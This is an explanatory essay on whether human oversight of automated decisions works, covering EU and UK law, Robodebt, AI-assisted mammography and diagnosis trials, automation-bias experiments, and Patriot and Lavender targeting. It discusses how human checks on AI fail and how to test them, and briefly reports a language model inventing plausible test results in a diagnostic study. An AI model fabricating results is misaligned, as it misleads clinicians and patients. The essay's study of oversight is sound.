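Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies mainly to the companies that build high-risk systems, including many that assess credit or entitlement to benefits. They must design each system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware that they may rely too much on the output, a tendency the Act calls automation bias. A separate provision requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

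Requiring people to be aware of automation bias is a modest safeguard, since explaining the bias to Skitka's students reduced only one of the two kinds of error it causes. Article 14 goes further for some systems that identify people by their faces or other physical traits, and generally requires two people to confirm each match separately. Separate checks may work better than joint checks did for Skitka's pairs, who sat together and did no better than people working alone.

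The rules for high-risk systems do not bind anyone yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments that year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit and public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover. Even then, they may not cover a system like Robodebt, because the Act's definition of AI excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people, such as dividing a salary by 26.

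In Britain, since 5 February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has treated a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement.

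The Act thus addressed rubber-stamping in British law, but it also made failing the test less serious. An organisation may now make most significant decisions entirely by machine if it tells the people affected, lets them comment, and gives them a way to contest the decision and obtain human intervention. Tighter restrictions remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. A British bank therefore has less reason than a German one to employ an officer just to sign off automated decisions. This may be more honest, since nobody will mistake an officer's signature for a judgement, but it also removes a reason to give officers enough time to judge cases themselves.

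### Whether requiring a human makes matters worse

Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that they wrongly expect people to notice and correct an algorithm's errors, which people are mostly unable to do. Green's more serious objection is that a promise of human oversight makes a flawed tool look safe enough to adopt, and when something goes wrong, the agency and its supplier can blame the person who was supposed to catch the error.

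The manual step that Australia added to Robodebt in 2017 supports Green's case. It made the scheme look more careful, while staff and software kept producing unlawful debts for more than two years. But the claim that people can't oversee algorithms is too broad. Australia's compliance officers had done better than averaging because they could phone an employer, and about a tenth of the bail judges in one large city beat the score they overruled. People seem able to correct a machine when they have relevant facts that it lacks and the freedom to act on them.

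Green would replace human oversight with what he calls institutional oversight. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it. This rightly puts the burden of proof on the agency, but institutions can be misled too. In April 2017 Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, reported that Robodebt calculated debts accurately from the information available. Officials had at first withheld the 2014 legal advice from the Ombudsman's office, then explained it away with a false account. Ministers cited the report for years as proof that the scheme was lawful, so an institution's approval legitimised the tool much as Green fears a human overseer will.

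Others think that human oversight can be made to work if organisations test it. An agency could plant known errors among the cases, as Yin and colleagues propose, and count how many the reviewers catch. If they catch 10%, nobody can still call them a safeguard. This answers Green's complaint that agencies assume oversight works without checking, and Green also proposes requiring much the same evidence. The weakness is that an agency may be free to ignore the result. Australia's department had a 2014 test that showed averaging failed almost completely, but the department went ahead with it because nothing obliged it to stop.

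Johann Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, puts more weight on organisation. Overseers may be incompetent or have the wrong incentives, so Laux borrows safeguards that democracies use against bad officials. Overseers would have to justify their decisions, serve limited terms, sometimes decide together and be accountable to others. These measures would have helped someone like Colleen Taylor only if the people hearing her complaint were not also responsible for the savings. Terry Carney ruled against averaging as a tribunal member while the scheme was still running. His *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* argues that Australia's reforms since the scandal protect individual rights better but do little about the structural causes of such failures.

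### A written step-down in Utah

An organisation can also decide in advance to make a machine's authority depend on a test. In January 2026, Utah announced a pilot in which the start-up Doctronic would use AI to renew prescriptions, under a state programme that relaxes some rules for companies testing AI. The pilot covers about 190 common medicines for patients who already have a prescription, and excludes painkillers and drugs for attention deficit disorder. Politico reported that doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine, after which the system would issue renewals in that class without a doctor's prior approval.

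This is a planned move away from case approval, and the number is written down before it begins. Anyone can find out when doctors stopped approving renewals for a given class of drug, whereas a bank could not say when an officer gradually stopped reading files. Counting each class separately makes sense because a system that handles blood pressure tablets well may be worse with antidepressants.

Whether 250 cases are enough depends on how often the system makes mistakes and how serious they are. If it is wrong in one renewal in 100, 250 cases have only an 8% chance of containing no errors. If it is wrong in one in 1,000, the chance is 78%, so a clean record can't rule out a rare mistake that might put someone in hospital. As a rule of thumb, 250 cases without an error show with 95% confidence only that the error rate is below about 1.2%.

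Even that assumes the doctors notice every error. If they catch only half, a system that is wrong once in 100 renewals has a 29% chance of finishing the review with no recorded errors. Doctors who see the machine's proposal before forming their own view may well miss some errors, as pilots and students did. Utah could measure this by adding a few deliberately wrong renewals to the 250 and stopping any that a doctor approves from reaching a pharmacy.

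## Medical screening: from two human readers to one

Utah decided in advance how many prescription renewals doctors would check before an AI could issue them alone. Breast screening is also handing decisions to AI, but in smaller steps, and researchers have measured the results of several. In many European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. A large Swedish trial used AI to cut this to one radiologist for most women, and in September 2026 a German company won approval for a system that clears some scans without a human reader.

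Reading mammograms is a more clearly bounded task than setting bail. The input is a set of images, and the answer is either to recall the woman for more tests or to send her home. Biopsies show which of the recalled women have cancer. If one of the other women is diagnosed with cancer before her next screening, the programme counts it as an interval cancer. Unlike a court that jails someone before trial, a screening programme therefore learns about many of its mistakes within two years.

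### Two readers for every scan

In Germany, two radiologists read each scan independently, and a consensus conference or arbitration may follow, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. A radiologist may read hundreds of images a week, nearly all of them normal. People easily miss abnormalities this rare, which is a good reason to have a second reader. Each reader catches some of what the other misses, and neither supervises the other.

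Screening programmes are short of radiologists, and having two read each scan requires a lot of them. By 2023 there was evidence that AI might replace one of the two readers. AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, reported on a study from Stockholm's Karolinska Institute in which AI and one radiologist did as well as two radiologists.

### How MASAI removed most second readings

The Swedish MASAI trial tested a different arrangement. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, a program scored each scan from 1 to 10 by how likely it was to show cancer. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. Lund University explains that the program also marked suspicious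 findings on the images for the radiologists.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, give the final results.

| Result | AI support | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers that screening detected | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
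| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41). The researchers had set out to test only whether removing second readings might raise the interval cancer rate by more than 20%. The data rule that out, though only just, since they are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more.

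Reading work fell by 44% in the interim results, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel. Double reading takes 200 readings for every 100 scans, so a 44% cut leaves about 112. Every scan had at least one reader, so only about one in eight had a second.

The higher detection rate is usually interpreted with too little care. The expert panel reports that screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. Screening with AI therefore found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only 0.2 fewer were found between screenings, so most of the extra cancers would not have been found in the next two years. Even if the rate of cancers found between screenings had not changed, the extra detections would have raised the share of cancers found at screening from about 74% to 78%.

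Finding those cancers early may save lives, but some of them might never have caused harm, in which case the women were treated unnecessarily. The expert panel thinks the benefit is real, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Gommers and colleagues also found that the share detected rose for invasive cancers but not for cancers still confined to where they started, which are the ones usually suspected of leading to unnecessary treatment. These are good reasons for optimism, but only later screening rounds can show whether the AI group goes on to have fewer advanced cancers.

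### What the radiologists still decided

In the MASAI trial, a radiologist read every scan and decided whether to recall the woman. The AI couldn't recall anyone or send anyone home. Its score determined only whether a second radiologist also read the scan, and people had set the threshold. About seven scans in eight had only one reader, so if that radiologist wrongly sent a woman home, no other person would notice the mistake.

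In MASAI, a person therefore still made each decision, but a second person no longer checked it. The remaining radiologist may also have lost some real authority, because the AI's marks guided where she looked. The trial can't show how much, because it compared the whole arrangement with double reading and did not test the scores and marks separately.

People who set such a rule may not know when its effect changes. *Performance across different versions* compared two releases of the same software on Norwegian scans. The older one, which MASAI used, gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, and the newer one gave it to 93.5%. If a programme kept MASAI's rule and installed the update, different women would get a second reader without anyone having discussed it. This update would probably help, but the programme would have to test each new version to find out whether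 it did.

### Clearing scans with no reader

As long as a person reads every scan, a programme can't cut its reading work by more than half. It can go further only by removing the last human reader from some scans.

Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues (2026) tested this on 31,301 women. If the AI classified a scan as low-risk, it was treated as normal and no human read it. Two radiologists read the rest with AI support. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* reports that the AI cleared 19,917 scans. The number of human readings fell by 63.6%, from 62,602 to 22,768. The AI strategy also found more cancers than standard double reading, according to AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*.

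None of these women depended on the AI alone, because the researchers also ran standard double reading on the same scans. This showed them which cancers the AI had missed and the radiologists had caught. A programme that adopted the strategy to save work would stop the double reading, and would then learn about the AI's misses only when women came back with cancer.

The programme could have radiologists read a random sample of the scans the AI cleared, but the sample would have to be large. Suppose one cleared scan in 1,000 contains a cancer that a radiologist could see. If radiologists read 5% of 19,917 cleared scans, or about 1,000, they could expect to find one cancer. If they found none, or two, the programme would still know very little about whether the AI had become worse.

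Vara, a Berlin company, won the September approval. According to TechRepublic's *AI Can Now Clear Some Mammograms Without a Radiologist's Review* (2026), its system has European certification to report some mammograms as normal without a radiologist's review. Certification allows screening programmes to use the system but doesn't require them to. A programme that used it would move straight from direct decision-making to rule-setting for the scans the system clears, with no period in which radiologists approved the AI's proposals one by one.

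Britain is moving more slowly. *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial*, from CNA (2026), reports that the trial will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years. The Royal College of Radiologists welcomes the trial in *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*, but warns that it won't meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

An AI system that does well on past scans may still need adjusting for new ones. An earlier British study, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested Google's system on 115,973 past mammograms, with 39 months of follow-up. The AI detected 54.1% of the cancers and the first human reader 43.7%. In a simulation, using the AI as the second reader cut reading time by 32% and raised detection by 17.7%. The researchers then ran the system at 12 sites without letting it affect anyone's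 care. The new scans differed enough from the old ones that the researchers had to reset the threshold at which the system flagged a scan. They were looking for such problems, and staff in a programme where people no longer read most of the scans might take longer to notice them.

### What radiologists do when the AI is wrong

MASAI measured how well radiologists and AI did together across a whole screening programme, in which the AI was usually right. It doesn't show what radiologists do when the AI is wrong, and the results of experiments on that question are much less encouraging.

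In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a scan looks. Each scan came with a rating supposedly from an AI. The first ten ratings were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the later ones. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
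|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped considerably, but when the suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced group gave the wrong rating more than half the time. All three groups also did not follow about a fifth of the correct suggestions. At these rates, the very experienced radiologists would rate about 71% of the 40 test scans correctly and the inexperienced ones 62%, compared with 70% for someone who copied every suggestion.

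The experiment probably makes the danger look greater than it is. An AI that is wrong on 30% of scans is much worse than one a hospital would buy, and a rating that is off by one step does not always change what happens to the woman. All the radiologists saw a suggestion with every scan, so the experiment also did not measure how many of the same mistakes they would have made alone.

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) avoided this last problem. Ten readers from Britain's national screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 scans without AI, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI. The researchers had deliberately included 14 cancers that the AI missed. The median reader found 71% of these cancers (about ten) without the AI but only 39% (five or six) with it.

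Eye-tracking cameras recorded where the readers looked. When the AI had missed a cancer, they fixed their gaze slightly less often, 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47. This fits the idea that people search less when a machine has found nothing, but the change in gaze is much smaller than the fall in detection. The readers may have looked in the right place and dismissed what they saw.

The same readers correctly cleared 39% of the normal scans that the AI wrongly flagged, compared with 21% when they read those scans alone. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one such scan. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious when reading it alone. The AI marked three areas but scored them only 10 to 35 out of 100, and after seeing this, only two readers still marked anything. Low scores seem to reassure readers even when the AI flags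 a scan.

These findings are compatible with MASAI's better detection rate. Suppose 100 women have cancer and the AI misses ten of them. If the reader's chance of finding each of those ten falls by 32 percentage points, as it did for Taib's readers, the reader finds about three fewer cancers. The AI offsets that loss if it raises the reader's chance of finding each of the other 90 by about four points. If the AI missed 30 cancers, it would need to raise the reader's chance of finding each of the remaining 70 by about 14 points. Screening as a whole can therefore improve even when every reader has a strong automation bias, provided that the AI misses few cancers. The women whose cancers it misses are still worse off than with an unassisted reader.

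Fear of blame may make some radiologists less willing to disagree with the AI. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reports research suggesting that doctors who do so are more likely to lose a malpractice suit. Under single reading, a radiologist who wrongly dismisses a mark also cannot point to a colleague who made the same mistake.

### Asking doctors to judge first

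If people stop looking because the AI has given its answer, an obvious remedy is to make them answer first. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, a randomised study published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026, tested this on 48 physicians classifying heart sounds. Neely (2026) summarises the study in *A human in the loop is not a control*.

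The researchers cut the AI's reliability from 90% to 60%, then 50%, then zero. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only six of them (12.5%) mentioned without prompting that the system had got worse, and 37.5% agreed that it had when asked directly. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) likewise concludes that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions.

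Some of the physicians had to form their own view before they saw the AI's answer. In the final block they were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. With so few physicians, this is better evidence that judging first doesn't help than that it does harm. Recording a first answer is still useful for measuring reliance on the AI, as in the loan officer's case, even if it doesn't reduce that reliance.

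However, the physicians must have rejected the AI's advice in at least 58% of cases in the final block, since all its answers there were wrong and they could answer correctly only by overriding it. Most of them seem to have treated the AI's errors as separate mistakes and never concluded that the system had broken down.

That failure is easier to fix than an individual doctor's weaknesses. A hospital that counted overrides across all its staff would almost certainly notice if they rejected a system's advice more than half the time. The paper recommends hospital-level monitoring, and Neely would also plant known errors, as Yin and colleagues propose.

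The task tested only one skill, and 38% of the physicians were still in training. The AI also failed much more suddenly than most systems do in practice. A slow decline might be even harder to notice, though it would do less harm each day.

### Giving each case to a person or to the machine

Double reading with AI is based on the assumption that a person and a machine together will do better than either alone. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 227 professional radiologists and chest X-rays from 324 patients. They read some X-rays with an AI's estimate of the chance that a condition was present and some without it, and sometimes also had the patient's medical history. The researchers scored the radiologists by how closely their assessments matched those of a panel of five specialists, because most of the conditions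 have no definitive test.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Optimally combining its estimates with a radiologist's reading would have beaten 86% of them. Yet seeing the estimates did not make the radiologists more accurate on average, and they took about 4% longer. The medical history, which the AI didn't have, did improve their readings. A meta-analysis likewise found that teams of humans and AI tend to perform worse than the better of the two alone.

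Agarwal and colleagues trace the failure to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's estimates too little weight, and they treated each estimate as fresh evidence even though the AI had looked at the same X-ray. In the model that best fits their answers,

log-odds after seeing the AI = 0.88 × own log-odds + 0.26 × weight of the AI's evidence

The log-odds are the logarithm of the chance that the condition is present divided by the chance that it is absent. The weight of the AI's evidence is the difference between the log-odds given by its estimate and the log-odds given by the condition's usual frequency. Someone who updated perfectly would multiply both terms by 1, but would count only the information the AI added to her own reading.

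Suppose 10% of patients have a condition. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the chance at 20%, and the AI then estimates 30%. She follows the formula and raises her estimate to about 30%. If the AI's estimate was based on the same shadow, it added no new information, and she should have stayed at 20%.

The double counting did the most harm when the AI's estimate was uncertain. The radiologists became more accurate when the estimate strongly indicated that a condition was absent, but less accurate when it fell in the middle of the range, and these losses cancelled out the gains.

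Agarwal and colleagues therefore looked for the best way to divide the work between radiologists and AI, assuming that a radiologist costs $10 a case and the AI costs nothing. For airspace opacity (cloudy areas in the lungs), the AI should decide almost every case if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. If a miss costs enough, radiologists should take part in about 51% of cases, mostly those where the AI is unsure, and in most of those cases they should not see its estimate. This division gave more accurate decisions than having radiologists read every case, with or without AI, and took less of their time.

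The Swedish trial also sorted cases by the AI's score, but it showed radiologists the AI's findings, which Agarwal and colleagues would mostly advise against. It still found more cancers. Marks on an image may be easier to use than a percentage, since a radiologist can look at the marked spot and judge it. MASAI doesn't show whether its readers would have done even better without the marks. Agarwal's radiologists also used an algorithm from 2019, and a more accurate one would presumably justify giving people fewer cases.

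Radiologists could also learn to use the estimates better. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that if radiologists correctly combined the AI's estimates with their own judgment, many more patients would do best with a radiologist and AI together. In their sample, 48% of radiologists already did better with AI than without. AuntMinnieEurope's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* describes a study from July 2026 in which AI brought general radiologists closer to the cancer detection rate of breast specialists, so radiologists with less specialist expertise may gain most from seeing the AI's results.

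### Colonoscopy after the AI arrived

In Dratsch's experiment, the experienced radiologists resisted wrong advice best. They had gained their experience by reading scans, so if AI takes over much of that reading, the next generation will get less practice. Evidence that doctors lose skill this way comes mainly from a Polish study of colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer.

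Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021 to highlight possible growths on the screen during the examination. Once the centres had the AI, the date of a patient's appointment determined whether the doctor used it. The researchers compared the three months before the AI was introduced with the three months after.

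| Period | Examinations | Share that found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before, without AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| After, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

Without the AI, the detection rate fell by 6 percentage points, which was unlikely to be chance (p = 0.009). The result alarmed many people because each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. If the drop reflects a real loss of skill, the loss took only three months.

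But the researchers did not randomly assign doctors or centres to start using AI, so another change over the winter could have caused the fall. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The patients may also have been different. The last row of the table supports these explanations. Even with the AI's help, doctors found adenomas in fewer patients than they had alone a few months earlier. Lost skill could explain that only if the AI did not make up for the loss.

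The doctors may also have kept their skill but become used to relying on the AI's alerts. That would be complacency rather than deskilling, and it might disappear after a few weeks without the AI. A stronger study would randomly assign some doctors to use AI for a year and others to work without it, then have both groups examine similar patients unaided. Until someone does this, the Polish result is a reason to test doctors' unaided skill regularly, but it doesn't establish that AI has damaged that skill.

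### Diagnosing patients on paper

A screening radiologist answers one question about one set of images. Microsoft's MAI-DxO does a much larger part of a doctor's job, because it chooses what to ask the patient and which tests to order before it gives a diagnosis. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* that compared the system with generalist physicians on simulated cases. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) reports that the system was right on 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for the physicians. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

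These physicians could use reference materials, which made the test fairer than an earlier one on 56 difficult cases. In the earlier test, the system was right about four times as often as physicians who had no access to colleagues, textbooks or the internet, according to Medical Economics, but few doctors work that way. The newer results on emergency cases also suggest that the system does well on more than rare puzzles.

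Both tests, however, used written cases rather than live patients. In the earlier one, described by Nori and colleagues (2025) in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, a language model held the case file and answered questions about it. If someone ordered a test that was not in the file, the model made up a plausible result. Nobody had to notice that a patient looked grey or was playing down his drinking. Every patient in the hard cases also had something seriously wrong, whereas a family doctor spends much of the day deciding that a patient probably needs no tests. A high score on such cases can't show how often the system would send healthy people for a biopsy.

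Microsoft's study shows that the AI is better than physicians at a bounded version of diagnosis, and the physicians' scores show that the task was hard for people. It would take a trial like MASAI, with real patients and two years of follow-up, to show whether patients would do better with the AI.

A doctor who approved the system's diagnoses would also be in a weaker position than a radiologist reading with AI. The radiologist has the whole image and can search the parts the AI did not flag. The doctor would have only the answers and test results the system had requested, unless she questioned the patient herself.

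## Military targeting: approval under time pressure

In military targeting, machines have gained authority mainly because they are fast and can handle many cases at once. There is little public evidence that they choose targets more accurately than people do. A doctor who doubts an AI's diagnosis can usually examine the patient again, but a missile crew that doubts a radar warning may have a minute to decide, and an intelligence officer with a long list of proposed targets may have less than that for each one.

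An army planning air strikes sets the pace of its officers' decisions by choosing how many targets they must approve in a day, whereas a crew facing an incoming missile can't choose how long it has to think.

### Patriot's two modes

Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptors at them. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only after an operator authorises the shot (case approval). In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it (exception monitoring).

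John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked on Patriot for more than 35 years. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), Hawley explains that engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. A nuclear war would have justified a high risk of mistakes. Patriot works at lower, more crowded altitudes, and its software handled ambiguous cases badly. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, the guidance to crews was not to use automatic mode.

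In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq's ballistic missiles came too fast for Patriot operators to keep controlling each step of an interception, so crews switched to automatic mode. The Army was very pleased with the results and kept relying on this mode. It also cut training and put less experienced people in the crews. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) describes control passing from the operators to the machine "by degrees" over 25 years, while training and procedures stayed much the same. Tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified what it was tracking, but the Army did not teach operators this. Patriot fits the argument for drift better than the bail courts do, although a person still had to select automatic mode.

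### Two friendly aircraft in eleven days

On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. The computer of a Patriot missile battery classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and showed it heading straight for the battery. The Patriot crew sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but got no answer, probably because the Tornado's transponder had lost power without alerting the airmen. The crew fired, killing both airmen.

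According to the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the crew had about a minute to decide, and the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if they had waited. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had given them little practice at recognising false alarms. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they knew little about what else was in the air. Waiting was probably the best check they had left, though it could have killed them if the Tornado had been a missile.

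Commanders responded by keeping launchers on standby, so that someone would take a second look before Patriot fired. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The step added as a human check had caused the launch, because the officer either did not know which mode the batteries were in or had forgotten.

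### What the inquiries said about trust

American investigators found no negligence by the crew that shot down the Tornado, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). On the second case, NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, and an Army board recommended reprimanding the officer at headquarters for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought the reprimand unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. The Army board's description of Patriot as "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard" supports much of this defence.

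American units fired Patriot missiles at 11 targets during the campaign. Nine were Iraqi ballistic missiles and two were friendly aircraft, so 18% of the engagements were mistakes. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition flights in those 30 days, so Patriot shot down roughly one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 flights. As with Michigan's fraud findings, a system can classify nearly every case correctly and still be wrong about a large share of the cases it flags. A crew that had watched Patriot track friendly aircraft correctly for weeks would have learned little from that about how far to trust an alarm.

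The Board judged the missile defence a substantial success, since none of the nine missiles did any damage. It also found that Patriot's largely automatic operation was designed for heavy missile attacks and suited this war badly, and it recommended giving operators more control. An Army briefing had already advised running Patriot manually, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

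Hawley doubts that putting a person back in charge is enough. A general described the crews' job to him as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic", and laboratory studies of monitoring give little reason to expect people to do it well. He thinks a system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic. He recommends long practice on difficult cases, so that crews learn when the machine is likely to be wrong. By 2017 the Army had added false alarms to its training but had not made it much longer.

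After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot from firing without Air Force permission, even in self-defence. People can evidently take authority back from a machine quickly when they are alarmed enough. But ballistic missiles often leave too little time to ask for permission, so the decision also largely removed the defence against them. No more missiles came, so the effect of losing that defence is unknown.

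Human judgement can also make things worse. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, cite the American warship *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the airliner as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

### The allegations about Lavender

Lavender is a program that the Israeli military has used in Gaza to mark people as suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The main allegations about it come from *‘Lavender’* (2024), Yuval Abraham's investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call. Its sources are unnamed, but Progressive Hub, which republished the investigation, describes them as six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war.

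| Claim | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Intelligence officers use AI to guide operations in Gaza | The Israeli military confirms it |
| Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people | Unnamed officers |
| Early in the war, officers could adopt its lists without checking its reasons or the raw intelligence | Unnamed officers |
| A reviewer spent about 20 seconds on each target, to make sure it was a man | One unnamed officer |
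| About 10% of its targets were wrong | +972 |
| The output is only advisory, and people make the key decisions | The Israeli military |

An extract in *Longreads* (2024) describes the 20-second check, and a column in *The Philadelphia Inquirer* (2024) gives the error rate and summarises the military's denial. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting in *The Washington Post*, think the claim that reviewers had only seconds was probably wrong. They think Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence that Israeli commanders had decided to accept. If so, much of the authority lay with whoever set that level, as it did with the Kentucky officials who decided which risk scores should mean release without money bail.

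The military's denial and the officers' allegations don't flatly contradict each other, because a program can be advisory on paper while reviewers approve nearly everything it proposes. Figures for how often reviewers rejected a target, and how often they were right, would help settle the matter.

If the officer's description is accurate, the check could catch a mistake only when the program had marked a woman. Even a conscientious reviewer would approve a man whom the program had mistaken for someone else.

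The 10% figure doesn't show whether Lavender was better or worse than the officers who used to choose targets, because it comes without a comparable figure for them. Such a comparison would also need an agreed definition of a militant and a reliable way to find out who was one. An army may never investigate whether a person it killed was a militant, whereas a bail court learns whether a released defendant comes back.

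### Who set the pace

At 20 seconds each, one officer could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days. At 20 minutes each, the reviews would take about 12,300 hours, which 50 officers could complete in 31 eight-hour days. That is a lot of work, but feasible for an army at war. So if the reviews were as short as alleged, the number of names does not explain why.

A man located tonight may be gone tomorrow, so officers have good reason to confirm quickly where he is. But whether he belongs to an armed group doesn't change from hour to hour, and they could have checked that before anyone went looking for him.

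The program also still made enough errors to justify longer checks. Suppose 20 minutes of an officer's time costs $30, the program is wrong about 10% of people, and a check of that length catches only one error in ten. Then 100 checks would cost $3,000 and prevent one mistaken strike on average. An army would find that too expensive only if it put a very low value on the lives of the person wrongly marked and anyone near him.

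Missile defence is different because the enemy decides how much time operators have. Hawley accepts that a large salvo of ballistic missiles would overwhelm operators who had to approve each shot, so an army that insisted on approval might fail to protect the people it was defending. That risk explains why Patriot has an automatic mode, but not why crews used it so routinely in 2003. The nine missiles came over 30 days, and the Army kept using automatic operation even though the large salvo it was adopted for never came and the skies were full of its own side's aircraft.

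Authority also moved differently in the two cases. Patriot's operators lost it gradually over many years. If Israeli commanders did give general approval to adopt Lavender's lists, they handed authority over deliberately, and practical necessity poorly describes their decision.

### Cadets and the public

The Army trained Patriot crews to trust their system. Two survey experiments suggest that people's reliance on military AI varies with their training and experience, although neither tested a working crew.

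Horowitz and Kahn surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; published in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2024). Each participant saw ten pictures of partly hidden aircraft, each for seven or ten seconds, and decided whether the aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. In most rounds they then received advice from an AI or a human analyst, described as either thoroughly tested or still in testing, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

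People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers about 20% of the time after receiving the AI's advice. The rate was 25% among people with a moderate background and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that complete novices are wary of AI, people who know a little trust it too much, and those who know more judge it better.

The curve is weaker evidence of automation bias than it looks, because it includes changes made after good advice as well as bad. Participants got only 53% of the practice rounds right, barely better than guessing. Someone that poor at the task would often be sensible to follow a well-tested AI, and the experimenters had not told participants that its advice was wrong about half the time. The experimenters also could not assign people a background in AI, so something else about the more knowledgeable participants may explain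 the difference.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 participants from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The last two rows below cover the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could check the advice against the picture.

| Result | Public | Cadets |
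|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong (adjusted estimate) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Recorded as rejecting correct advice, as a share of all these rounds | 45.1% | 44.4% |

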